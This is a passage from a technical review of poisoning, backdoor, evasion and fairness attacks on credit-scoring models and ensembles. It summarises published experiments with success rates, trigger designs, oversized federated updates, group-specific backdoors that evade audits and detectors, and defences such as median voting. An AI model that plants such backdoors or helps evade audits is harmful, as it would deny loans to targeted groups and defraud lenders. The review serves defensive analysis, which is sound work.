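Pleiter and colleagues tested three neural networks designed for tabular data (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and repeated the attacks on XGBoost. One of their data sets has 589,000 loan records with 68 features. Unpoisoned models classified about 67% of these records correctly, and the attacks hardly changed that accuracy. When the trigger was a single out-of-bounds value, poisoning 3% of the records was enough for a success rate of about 100% in all but one combination of model and data set. The in-bounds trigger also required poisoning up to 3% of the records. XGBoost was no safer, and most attacks on it reached a 100% success rate with very little poisoning.

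For a loan data set of that size, 3% is more than 10,000 records, which is far more than a fraud ring could supply by taking out loans. But some attacks needed far fewer poisoned records. On a data set about forest types, 37 were enough to plant a backdoor in TabNet.

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack, adding the trigger only to records that already had the target outcome. Accomplices could do this by taking out loans and repaying them. The attack worked more than 90% of the time in most experiments, but on the loan data it needed about twice the poisoning rate.

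The backdoor contributed little to some of the high success rates. On HIGGS, a set of particle-physics records, the in-bounds values made even an unpoisoned model predict the attacker's class in most cases.

In *CatBack*, three of the same researchers (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) later designed a trigger that can also use categories. They first replace each category with a number based on its frequency, from 0 for the most common to nearly 1 for the rarest. They then train a model on these numbers and calculate a single list of changes that pushes records towards the attacker's chosen class while keeping them close to common values. They add this list to a small share of the training records, round the results to valid categories, and relabel the records. The same list produces different altered records because each record starts with different values.

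The calculation requires a model with gradients, which boosted trees lack. For XGBoost, the researchers calculated the changes on TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data. These are the results with 1% of the records poisoned:

| Data set | Class the attacker wants | Share of all records in that class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | low income | 76% | 99.1% | 85.1% (85.2%) |
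| Census income | high income | 24% | 98.5% | 85.4% (85.2%) |
| Bank marketing | customer declines | 53% | 93.6% | 84.7% (85.3%) |
| Bank marketing | customer accepts | 47% | 95.2% | 84.9% (85.3%) |
| Card fraud | legitimate | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.96% (99.95%) |
| Card fraud | fraud | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.96% (99.95%) |

The third column shows roughly what a trigger with no effect would score if the test included records already in the attacker's class, so the fifth row is no evidence of a working backdoor. The sixth row is much stronger evidence, but its trigger makes transactions look fraudulent, which would not help a card thief.

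The results show that a trigger can transfer from a neural network to boosted trees, but CatBack's elaborate design may be unnecessary for trees. With 2% of the records poisoned, a much simpler trigger that put random but valid values in about 8% of the columns succeeded against XGBoost 99.98% of the time on the census data and 99.7% on the bank marketing data, compared with 99.5% and 97.3% for CatBack. CatBack's design helped more against the neural networks.

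Tajalli and colleagues also reran the in-bounds attack from 2023. It succeeded 2% to 19% of the time on the census data, depending on the model, but 99% of the time against XGBoost on the bank marketing data, so a success rate on one data set is a poor guide to the rate on another.

In their main experiments, the attacker could see all the training data. With access to only a tenth of it, the attack on XGBoost still succeeded 95% of the time on the census data and 83% on the smaller bank marketing set. It also worked on Vertex AI, a Google service that chooses and trains a model automatically, with success rates of 97% to 100%. The service gave no warning about the data.

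Checking the records for outliers did not help either. The poisoned census data contained 520 altered records. One standard outlier detector flagged 520 records, none of them poisoned. Another caught 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones.

XGBoost is itself an ensemble of trees, but all its trees learned from the same poisoned data. The same is true of the insurance and card-fraud experiments below.

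### Insurance and card fraud

The insurance experiments show how much the result depends on the task. Kühlem and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network on 11,123 health insurance records to predict how much a person would claim. One trigger combined heart disease, a particular city and the job of accountant. Adding a single record with this trigger and a low claim halved the models' predictions for that same record. This is partly memorisation, so the researchers also tested 20 variants that shared little except the trigger. Very few added records lowered the predictions for these variants too, though by less, and the models' overall error barely changed.

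On a second task, detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, similar attacks mostly failed. The training set had 12,335 claims, and the attacker usually had to add at least 200 identical records before the models classified the attacker's claim as legitimate. Removing duplicates would have stopped these attacks. When the added records shared only the trigger, no attack worked on the boosted trees, even with 1,000 records.

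Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had rare categories that strongly influenced the prediction, which make good triggers. The fraud models were also simpler, and they flagged 44% of honest claims, so it was hard to get a fraudulent claim through. With boosted trees, smaller trees made the health model more resistant, and a much more complex fraud model was far easier to attack. A lender that keeps its trees small may therefore gain some protection, though its model will probably be less accurate.

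Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, compared the two attacks on card-fraud data. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the legitimate training records, then trained random forests, AdaBoost (an early form of boosting) and XGBoost. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a model that ranks every fraud above every legitimate transaction. The best result under attack was 0.89, for random forests with a backdoor. AdaBoost had the worst, 0.62, when the attacker chose strategically which labels to flip.

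The researchers conclude that strategic label flipping does the most damage and that random forests resist backdoors best. The first conclusion fits the purpose of label flipping, which is to make a model worse in general. The score alone is not enough to establish the second, because a forest could classify ordinary transactions well and still give the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present.

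### Poisoned examples for pretrained networks

An attacker can poison pretrained networks such as TabPFN without any training, by tampering with the labelled loans that the lender supplies as context. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on the task of recognising cyberattacks in network traffic records. They put the trigger into 10 of 2,000 context records and labelled these harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of the triggered attacks as harmless, and a similar network, TabICL, 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic changed little.

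The trigger was deliberately conspicuous, with some features set ten standard deviations above the mean. Both networks were also almost perfectly accurate on this task, but loan repayment is much harder to predict. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records went into the context caused no consistent loss of accuracy, even when choosing 20% of them.

This kind of poisoning could corrupt a single member of an ensemble. If a lender keeps a separate context table for its pretrained network, an attacker can alter that table without affecting the other members. The lender can remove the backdoor by deleting the poisoned records, since the attack doesn't change the network's parameters. But if the lender trains the other members on the same loans, those members may learn the trigger too.

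### Replacing a model with a corrupted one

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments closest to a one-member attack. The models read a bank customer's card history as a sequence of merchant codes, which identify the type of shop. The trigger is one or two rare codes at the end of the history. A customer could produce it by making two small purchases in unusual kinds of shop.

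The researchers first poisoned 10% of the training data, with mixed results depending on the model and task. They then considered an attacker who replaces the bank's working model with a corrupted copy. The copy has to behave like the original, because the bank might notice the swap by running both models on the same customers and comparing the answers.

One method copies the original model and changes only the numbers that represent two rare merchant codes, which serve as the trigger. For customers who have never used those codes, the copy gives exactly the same predictions as the original. In tests on predicting whether a customer was married, the trigger produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of network. A trigger with no effect would have scored about 37%, because the original models were wrong that often. The trigger worked much less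 well on two smaller data sets, used to predict customers' age group and whether they would leave the bank, and it had little effect on some networks.

The other method builds a model with three outputs: a normal answer, a corrupted answer, and a detector that decides which of the two to give. The method resembles the signature check described earlier, but it learns to recognise the trigger instead of using cryptography. The detector was right at least 98.8% of the time, and the corrupted output gave the attacker's answer for 95% to 99.9% of triggered histories. However, the copy was less well hidden, because it agreed with the original model on only 71% to 89% of ordinary customers, so a careful comparison could reveal the swap.

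A bank that used such a model alongside four others would have an ensemble with one corrupted member. But Ermilova and colleagues tested each model alone, and none of their tasks was credit scoring. Their original models were also weak, with accuracies of 55% to 64% on tasks where guessing would give about 50%.

### From a member's success rate to the ensemble's

In the earlier example of a vote among five independent members that each refuse 80% of bad applicants, a backdoor that always works on its own member gets 18.1% of triggered applications approved. When the backdoor fails, at least three of the other four members must approve by mistake, which happens 2.7% of the time. The ensemble's success rate is therefore

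ensemble's rate = 2.7% + 15.4% × member's rate

The probability that one member of five is pivotal, calculated earlier, is 15.4%. If the backdoor's success rate on a member is 95%, its success rate on the ensemble is 17.3%. Raising the member's rate to 100% would add less than one percentage point to the ensemble's.

The result is very different if several members learn the same trigger from shared data. The following figures assume that each of them responds to it 95% of the time:

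| Members that learned the trigger | Bad applications with the trigger that the ensemble approves |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 17.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 45.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 90.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.9% |

The same 95% success rate on one member can therefore mean a success rate of 17% or almost 100% on the ensemble. Voting helps an attacker who has poisoned every member's data, as long as each member responds to the trigger more than half the time. If each responded only 40% of the time, voting would reduce the rate to 32%.

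When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, the attack's success rate on one member is not enough to calculate its success rate on the ensemble, because the size of the false output also matters. Suppose the lender averages five default probabilities and grants loans below 0.20. Outputs of 0.05 and 0.15 from the corrupted member both count as successes for that member, because both are below the cut-off. If it outputs 0.05, the applicant gets the loan when the other four average less than (1 − 0.05) / 4 = 0.2375. If it outputs 0.15, they must average less than 0.2125.

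Suppose that, among applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, the other four members' outputs average less than 0.2375 for 10% and less than 0.2125 for 4%. A backdoor that works on its member 95% of the time would then get loans for 9.5% of these applicants with the first output and 3.8% with the second.

Experiments with two classes usually count an attack as successful if the output falls on the attacker's side of 0.5. Lowering one member's predicted probability of default from 0.60 to 0.45 would therefore count, but it would lower the average of a five-member ensemble by only 0.03. A lender that rejects applicants above 0.20 would still refuse the loan, even if it used that member alone. Researchers would have to report the outputs themselves for readers to predict the effect on an average.

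These calculations assume that the trigger does not affect the uncorrupted members. Those members receive the same application, though, so a trigger in an important column can shift their outputs in either direction.

### Changing the application without corrupting anything

An attacker may not need a backdoor. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked intact models by changing only the input. Their method ranks the features by their influence on the prediction, then changes the most influential ones until the decision flips. To keep the changes small, it then moves the features back towards their original values for as long as the new decision holds. Apart from the ranking, the search uses only the model's decisions, not its probabilities.

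On a credit card approval data set, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time against XGBoost, 95.9% against a random forest and 96.8% against TabPFN. Before the attack, the models were 78% to 81% accurate. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier attack on the same data that succeeded 32% of the time against a decision tree and 76% against an ensemble.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a lender. The attack could change any column, including facts that a lender can check, as long as the new values were valid for that column. On this data set it also needed all ten rounds of changes it was allowed, and a lender might notice somebody submitting ten versions of one application.

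*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacks to changes that an applicant could plausibly make. It used almost 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. The main attacks could change income, the debt-to-income ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit such as credit cards. Each value could move by up to a tenth of its range. For income, that may still be a large lie, because a few borrowers earn far more than the rest and so widen the range.

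Without an attack, logistic regression identified 75.8% of the borrowers who later defaulted. When these borrowers' records were altered to look safer, it identified 65.0%, missing about one in seven of those it had caught before. A neural network's detection rate fell from 77.3% to about 70%. The most damaging attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that flips each decision. It reduced the detection rate of a transformer (a newer type of neural network) from 75.9% to 50.5%. All these attacks used full knowledge of the model, which an ordinary applicant would not have.

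The researchers then tried adversarial training, altering a fifth of the training records as an attack would. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the best overall results for the transformer, which identified 75.6% of defaulters under DeepFool and 95.4% under the fixed-size attacks, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered records. The 95.4% is higher than the 75.0% it identified without any attack, because the model had learned to recognise the alteration. An applicant who lied by a different amount might be harder to catch.

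Protection against one attack often did not carry over to another. Training the transformer on random extreme values, for example, reduced the share of defaulters it identified under DeepFool from 50.5% to 46.7%.

A false income affects every member that uses income, so falsifying an application may achieve about as much as corrupting one member. In the Lending Club experiment, the fixed-size attack raised the share of defaulters whom logistic regression would approve from 24.2% to 35.0%. In the voting example above, a backdoor in one of five members raised approvals of bad applicants from 5.8% to 17.3%, a similar increase in percentage points. The comparison is rough because the first result comes from an experiment on a single model and the second from a calculation. An attacker could also combine the two methods, using a modest lie to make an application borderline and a trigger to get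 it approved.

A backdoor has other advantages. Kazoom and colleagues' method has to run a new search for every applicant, while one trigger works for everyone who can match it, including people whom the corrupted member would otherwise clearly refuse. The trigger can also consist of true details. A lender can ask for proof of income, but it has no reason to question two small purchases or the last digits of a loan amount. A backdoor can also respond to something in other people's applications, such as their postcode, and cause the lender to refuse them even though they did nothing to trigger it deliberately.

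## Experiments that make decisions biased against a group

Biasing credit decisions against a group requires changing many decisions, mostly about people the attacker has never met, while getting a loan for an accomplice requires changing only one. A corrupted member receives every application, so an attacker can use it to try to add bias, but in a vote it can change only the decisions where its vote determines the outcome, which limits the bias it can add. Most published experiments test one dishonest participant in federated training, or poisoned training data for a single model, rather than a corrupted member of an ensemble.

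### How much bias one member can add

Suppose a lender uses a majority vote and an attacker makes one member refuse everybody in group B. An applicant from B loses a loan only if the vote would have approved it by a single vote and the corrupted member's approval was part of that majority. Therefore

fall in B's approval rate ≤ share of B's applicants approved by a single vote that includes the corrupted member's

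This share is at most the share of B's applicants for whom the member is pivotal, and it is usually smaller because the vote already refuses some of those applicants.

In the example below, the lender approves 60% of group A's applicants and 55% of group B's. A one-vote majority that includes the corrupted member approves 12% of B's applicants. For the last row, a one-vote majority that includes this member refuses 8% of A's applicants.

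| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Demographic parity gap | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.92 |
| Member refuses all of B | 60% | 43% | 17 points | 0.72 |
| Member also approves all of A | 68% | 43% | 25 points | 0.63 |

A lender that stores the individual votes can estimate the limit from its own records. If a five-member ensemble approves 20% of B's applicants by three votes to two, each member is in the majority in three-fifths of those cases on average, which gives the 12% used here. If the lender suspects that a member is already corrupted, it should instead count B's applicants who were refused by one vote, with that member voting to refuse. Their share of all B's applicants is the most by which the member can have lowered B's approval rate.

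Most of the people who lose loans would have repaid them. In an ensemble of five independent members that are each 80% accurate, if one member refuses everybody in B, approvals fall from 94.2% to 81.9% among B's good borrowers, but only from 5.8% to 2.7% among its bad borrowers. The equalized odds gap rises from zero to 12.3 points.

A corrupted member can increase bias even without information about anyone's group. Suppose each member correctly approves 90% of good borrowers in group A but only 80% in group B, perhaps because B's credit files contain less information. The uncorrupted vote approves 99.1% and 94.2%, a gap of about 5 points. If one member then votes to refuse everyone, the rates fall to 94.8% and 81.9%, and the gap grows to about 13 points because the votes on B's good borrowers were closer.

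The median limits the attack as much as the vote does, but averaging may not limit it at all. With averaging and the earlier cut-off of 0.20, one member of five can block every loan, so it could reduce B's approval rate to zero. An attacker might refuse fewer people to avoid notice.

### One participant that trains for unfairness

In horizontal federated learning, participants with different customers train one shared model, and a server combines the updates they send. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, tested what happens when one of ten participants deliberately makes its copy unfair. The attacker keeps its genuine data but changes what it trains for:

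minimise: prediction loss − λ × fairness gap

The prediction loss measures ordinary errors, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to bias relative to accuracy. The attacker subtracts the second term, which a participant that wanted a fair model would add, so training rewards a larger gap. The gap's gradient is hard to calculate because the gap depends on yes-or-no decisions. The attacker can estimate the gradient by shifting the parameters slightly in each direction and measuring the gap after each shift. It then sends its update to the server, as the other participants do, in each of 50 rounds.

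The table shows the demographic parity gap, in percentage points, on two of the five data sets. Adult is a US census data set for predicting who has a high income, and Default contains records of credit card defaults.

| How the server combines updates | Adult: no attacker | One of ten | Two of ten | Default: no attacker | One of ten | Two of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 20.1 |
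| Median of each parameter | 38.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| Krum (keeps the most typical update) | 26.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| FairFed | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| FairTrade | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 9.0 |

On Adult, one attacker added 7.2 points under plain averaging but 2.1 under the median. On Default, the credit dataset, one attacker added 2.1 points under plain averaging and 3.4 under the median. With two attackers, the median did better on both datasets. The paper reports averages over ten runs without a measure of spread, so differences of one or two points between rules may be due to chance.

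Under plain averaging, accuracy with one attacker rose from 70.8% to 72.4% on Adult and from 62.2% to 63.0% on Default. But these models were less accurate than a model that always predicted the larger class, which makes up about 75% of the records in Adult and 78% in Default. It is therefore unclear whether a well-tuned credit model would also keep its accuracy under the attack.

The last two rows show methods designed for fairness. FairFed gives less weight to participants whose fairness gap differs from the overall one. It did no better than plain averaging, which the researchers attribute to having divided the records at random, because FairFed targets bias caused by differences in the participants' data. FairTrade has each participant train for fairness locally and searches for a balance between fairness and accuracy. It had by far the smallest fairness gap on Adult, even under attack.

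Kasyap and colleagues also divided the Adult records by an attribute, to imitate banks with different local customers. With this split, one attacker raised the gap between the two groups under plain averaging from 31.4 to 59.1 points. Two attackers raised it to 98.6 points, so the model's predictions almost completely separated the groups. This attack was much easier to notice, because accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6% with one attacker and 50.3% with two.

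### The "up to 90%" claim

The paper's abstract says that the attack increased bias by up to 90% with a single attacker. This figure comes from KDD, another census data set, where the gap under FairTrade rose from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The researchers divided the increase by the gap after the attack:

(1.0 − 0.1) / 1.0 = 90%

Dividing by the original gap, which is more usual, would give 900%. Either way, the increase is 0.9 points, equivalent to changing nine decisions per 1,000 people in one group. The increase on Adult was eight times as large, at 7.2 points, but the same method gives only 16%.

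A small gap in approval rates can matter when few applicants are approved. If a lender approved 6.5% of one group and 5.5% of another, the gap would be one percentage point, but the disparate impact ratio would be 0.85. Readers need the approval rates as well as the change in the gap to judge how serious an attack is.

### Oversized updates

The attacker in that study trains in the ordinary way but with a different objective, then sends the resulting update. In *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023), the attacker instead calculates what to send so that the average equals the model it wants. It first estimates the honest updates by training on its own data. Suppose ten participants have equal weight, the nine honest ones would each change a parameter by 1, and the attacker wants an average change of 3. It sends 10 × 3 − 9 × 1 = 21. With thirty participants, it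 would send 61. Adding honest participants does not weaken this attack as long as the server accepts updates of any size.

Rance and Svoboda tested this on photographs in ten classes, aiming to preserve accuracy on two classes and ruin it on the other eight. One attacker began after 80 rounds of honest training.

| Participants | Accuracy on the two favoured classes | Accuracy on the other eight | Overall accuracy (without an attack) |
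|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4% | 0.3% | 18.9% (91.0%) |
| 10 | 91.6% | 0.7% | 18.9% (91.0%) |
| 30 | 87.1% | 0.1% | 17.5% (86.9%) |

The attack would be easy to notice, because the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 19%. The experiment also concerned types of object, not groups of people. It is mainly evidence that one participant in thirty can dominate an average when contributions are not limited. The researchers suggest that an attacker could aim for a milder imbalance, but they did not test this.

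Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PFATTACK*, combined oversized updates with a much smaller change to the model. Their attacker wants to undo fairness measures that the participants have agreed on. Because such measures often reduce accuracy, the attacker could be a lender that wants to regain that accuracy and does not want to harm anyone in particular.

The attacker first trains a model on its own data without any fairness measure, and compares how often this model and the shared one give favourable predictions to each group. It then trains the shared model further, emphasising the records that will restore the original difference between groups. It divides the resulting change by its weight in the server's average, so that averaging brings the change back to its intended size. The attacker may not know this weight, since some fairness methods adjust weights every round, but it can find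 out by sending an update in one round and measuring how far the shared model moves.

The experiments used 955,688 records from the American Community Survey, divided by state among 51 participants, with white and non-white people as the two groups. The two tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. A single attacker, active only in the last two of 20 rounds, clearly increased the demographic parity gap under four combinations of fairness methods, and accuracy rose. Five or ten attackers had about the same effect as one.

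The gap also increased when the server used a trimmed mean, a median or Krum. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the attacker's model differs only slightly from the shared one, so its update looks ordinary even after scaling. Kasyap and colleagues similarly found that these rules reduced the added bias in some cases but did not prevent it. Honest participants may reverse the change in later rounds, so the attacker needs to know roughly when training will end.

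### What carries over to an ensemble

All these systems average parameters during training rather than votes on an application, so they produce a single model. There are no uncorrupted members to outvote it, so the attack is not limited to pivotal applications. Removing the attacker after training does not undo the attack, because its influence remains in the shared parameters, and the lender has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. With an ensemble, the lender can drop a corrupted member and keep the rest.

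The training objective carries over to ensembles, since a dishonest vendor could minimise prediction loss minus a weighted fairness gap and deliver a model that is both accurate and biased. As one member of a majority vote, that model could lower a group's approval rate only within the limit derived above. Extreme outputs are the ensemble counterpart of oversized updates, because they let one member dominate an average of log-odds.

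A server can also give unfair participants less weight. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose the rule

weight of participant k = (η − F_k) / Σ (η − F_j), summed over all participants

where F is the gap between two groups' approval rates among people with a good outcome, as measured on the participant's own data, and η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01, the attacker's gap is 0.85 and two honest participants each have a gap of 0.22. The attacker's weight is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.79 + 0.79), or 9%, instead of a third. Trivedi and colleagues prove that a participant's weight always falls as its gap rises. If the server also caps the size of every update, this limits how far the attacker can move the shared model in a round.

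They tested the rule with three participants, one of which trained for unfairness. Compared with plain averaging, the rule cut the attacker's weight from 21% to 5% on credit card default data from Taiwan, and from 40% to under 1% on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. The effect on bias was much smaller. On German Credit, the gap in the honest participants' models was 36.4 points, against 39.0 under plain averaging. The rule did not clearly improve fairness on the Taiwanese data. On Adult, it gave honest participants no advantage, because their models were already so unfair that the attacker hardly stood out.

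The proofs assume that every participant reports its gap honestly. If the attacker in the example reported 0.22, its weight would return to a third. The system can also be unfair when every participant's score is fair. For example, one bank might approve all of its good applicants, 99% of whom belong to group A, while an equally large bank refuses all of its good applicants, 99% of whom belong to group B. Each bank treats both groups alike, but across the two banks, 99% of A's good applicants get a loan, compared with 1% of B's. Trivedi and colleagues include a computer-checked example with the same 98-point gap.

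### Poisoning the data of a single model

Research on fairness attacks began with poisoned training data. In 2020, Solans, Biggio and Castillo proposed an attack that uses a loss function aimed at fairness measures to choose poisoned records. That year, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues showed that attackers can also manipulate algorithms designed to be fair.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues added two methods in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) and tested them on German Credit and two other data sets. Their influence attack strengthens the statistical link between a person's group and which side of the decision boundary the person's record falls on, and how far from it. Their anchoring attack places poisoned records close to chosen real ones to pull the boundary past them. For comparison, they also tested an attack aimed only at accuracy, which did not necessarily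 increase bias.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) first consider an attacker who wants a model that uses only a person's group. Such a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap both reach 100 points. The attacker adds training records in which the label always matches the group and the other features have random values. Chan and Tong prove that enough of these records will produce exactly this behaviour in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies the evidence from each feature. The link between group and label becomes arbitrarily strong, while the other features stop carrying information.

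Generating records from random values wastes many of them, so the practical version of the attack uses real records. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds people whose predicted outcome does not match their group, and adds copies of their records with the label changed to match the group. The attacker then retrains the substitute and repeats the process.

The table shows the changes on German Credit, in percentage points, when the attacker added one poisoned record for every real one. It compares this attack with the version of the anchoring attack that picks its targets at random and keeps the most unfair result.

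| Model | New attack: accuracy | New attack: demographic parity gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −23.5 | +78.2 | −6.5 | +37.2 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 | +63.7 | −10.0 | −4.1 |
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +27.3 | −6.5 | +4.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +15.2 | −1.5 | −8.3 |

Half of the combined training data was poisoned in these experiments, and accuracy fell by 19 to 41 points, whereas the abstract describes a small fraction of poisoned records and an effect on accuracy comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. In logistic regression, the older attack added almost half as much bias as the new one, with about a quarter of the accuracy loss. The new attack's advantage is that it also works on decision trees, where the older one slightly reduced the demographic parity gap. Trees are more relevant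 to lenders, although a single tree is much simpler than a boosted model.

Both attacks corrupt the training data of one model. In an ensemble, the limit on added bias applies only if just one member is trained on the poisoned data.

### Backdoors that affect only one group

The attacks described so far make a model biased all the time, so a lender can detect the bias by comparing approval rates on ordinary test data. A backdoor can hide the bias until a trigger appears. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) built such a backdoor into models that classify text by poisoning 15% of the training data. In the main experiment, the attacker aimed to make a model that detects toxic comments classify toxic comments about Jewish topics as harmless.

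The researchers first put the trigger into comments about the target group and labelled them harmless, but the model learned to classify comments containing the trigger as harmless whichever group they were about. They then added the trigger to comments about other groups and kept the correct labels, which taught the model to ignore the trigger in those comments. This also weakened the trigger's effect on comments about the target group, so they finally used a substitute model to find more effective trigger words.

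| Poisoning | Attack success rate, target group | Attack success rate, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and false labels for the target group | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Also the trigger with correct labels for the other group | 79.5% | 24.4% |
| Also optimised trigger words | 91.1% | 21.8% |

On comments without the trigger, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.4% and the difference in accuracy between the groups rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points, so an ordinary fairness audit would find almost nothing. On comments with the trigger, the difference was 45.5 points. An earlier attack that flipped the target group's labels was easy to detect because it produced a difference of 75.8 points on clean comments and reduced accuracy to 71.2%.

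Two standard backdoor detectors performed little better than guessing. One caught 6 of 50 corrupted models and the other caught 9, although each had caught at least 45 of 50 models with conventional backdoors. Both detectors search for a trigger that works on everybody, but this attack's trigger does not. Searching separately within each group raised the share of correct verdicts from 54% to 70%, in a test on only 20 models.

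In an ensemble, voting would shrink the difference. If members err independently and the corrupted one is equally often pivotal in both groups, then

gap added to the vote = pivotal share × difference between the member's refusal rates

Suppose a credit model had a similar backdoor that made it refuse 91.1% of one group's triggered applications and 21.8% of another's, a difference of 69 points. If the model were one of five voting members, each 80% accurate, its vote would decide the outcome in 15.4% of cases (the pivotal share), and the difference in the ensemble's decisions would be about 11 points. That is still a large gap, and an audit without the trigger would also miss it.

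It is less clear how the trigger would get into a loan application, since applicants have no reason to add something that harms them. The attacker could use a naturally occurring value, such as a postcode, but a common value would also appear in the audit's test data, and a rare one would affect few people. A dishonest broker or data supplier could instead insert the trigger into other people's applications. If they knew each applicant's group, they could use an ordinary backdoor and add the trigger only to the targeted group's applications. A group-specific backdoor lets them add the same trigger to every application they handle, which looks less suspicious than treating applicants differently.

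### Backdoors that survive later training

A lender that downloads a pretrained model may train it further on its own data, which often weakens a backdoor. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) describes a group-specific backdoor designed to survive such training. The attacker corrupts the whole model before publishing it, as a dishonest supplier of one ensemble member could. The models answer questions about images, and the trigger combines a faint pattern in the image with extra words in the question.

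The attacker simulates the user's later training by repeatedly training its model on clean data from the same field, then adjusts the trigger so that it still works. The attacker also changes how the model represents images internally, so that the trigger moves images of the target group together into a separate region but leaves those of the other group where they were.

The next table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women on triggered images, in percentage points. The ranges cover three methods of further training.

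| Attack | Skin images: at release | Skin images: after two rounds of further training | Chest X-rays: at release | Chest X-rays: after two rounds of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu's | 49.2 | 27.6–33.0 | 22.7 | 13.7–15.3 |
| TrojFair | 64.3 | 8.8–10.1 | 34.1 | 1.0–7.7 |
| BadFair, adapted to images | 55.7 | 5.9–7.3 | 32.1 | 1.6–3.6 |

The older attacks were stronger at release but later largely disappeared. In another test, the user mixed earlier training data into the later rounds, a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it has learned. This strengthened the new backdoor, which the model had also learned.

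The bias was sometimes visible without the trigger. On skin images, the difference in accuracy between men and women was 8.4 points at release, large enough for an auditor to question. It fell below 1.5 points only after the further training. On chest X-rays, the difference was 5.4 points at release and between 1.4 and 5.2 points afterwards. An audit of the downloaded model might therefore find a problem that an audit of the final version would miss. None of these experiments used credit data, and nobody has shown that the same method works on boosted trees.

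### Using bias that is already there

An attacker may be able to exploit information about groups that an uncorrupted model contains. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) call their method Backdoor-as-a-Service, although it installs no backdoor. The attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. They use a genetic algorithm to search for a fixed set of changes to an image that makes the model's outputs match the answers to a different question. The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates.

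The researchers' main target was a commercial-grade filter that sorts images into "normal" and "not safe for work". The attacker applied the same changes in brightness, colour, compression and shape to every photograph of a face, then used the filter's answer to guess whether the person was black or white. In three runs, the guesses were right for 73%, 84% and 86% of the test photographs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Guesses about gender, and about whether the person was older than 25, were right 64% to 66% of the time. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the search for suitable changes ended with white faces mapped to "not safe for work". The researchers see this as a possible sign, but not proof, of bias in the filter's training data.

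The attack extracts information about a person's group from a model that was never meant to provide it. It does not change how the filter treats ordinary users. A credit model that does not receive an applicant's ethnicity may still respond to features linked to ethnicity, so removing that field does not guarantee equal treatment. Someone who controls part of the input, such as a broker, might search for changes that lower one group's scores more than another's. Cerreta and Costa did not test this, and a loan application has far fewer values to alter than a photograph.

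The search can also need up to about 26 million queries for each set of changes, which took around five hours on a single graphics card with a copy of the filter. No lender would process that many applications from one source, but an attacker could run the search on its own copy of a vendor's model. Query limits would probably make an attack on a live service much harder, though the researchers did not test them. They tested slight shifts, blurring, compression and changes in brightness after the attacker's alterations, and none reduced accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points.

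## Experiments with detecting, outvoting and replacing a corrupted member

A lender that suspects that one of its models is corrupted can limit that model's influence, try to find and remove it, or train a replacement from the whole ensemble. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on images, spam filters and language models that grade answers. In most of these tests the corrupted member often gave bad outputs, but a backdoor in a credit model might affect only one application in a thousand. Few of the tests included an attacker who knew about the defence.

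### Outvoting with the geometric median

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. A panel of several graders usually reports the average of their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, analyse what happens when some of the graders fail. In their model, grader i's scores are normally right on average, but with probability αᵢ its score comes from some other distribution, which an attacker may choose. If that distribution has mean μᵢ and the true score is y, then the average of N graders has an expected error of

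(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

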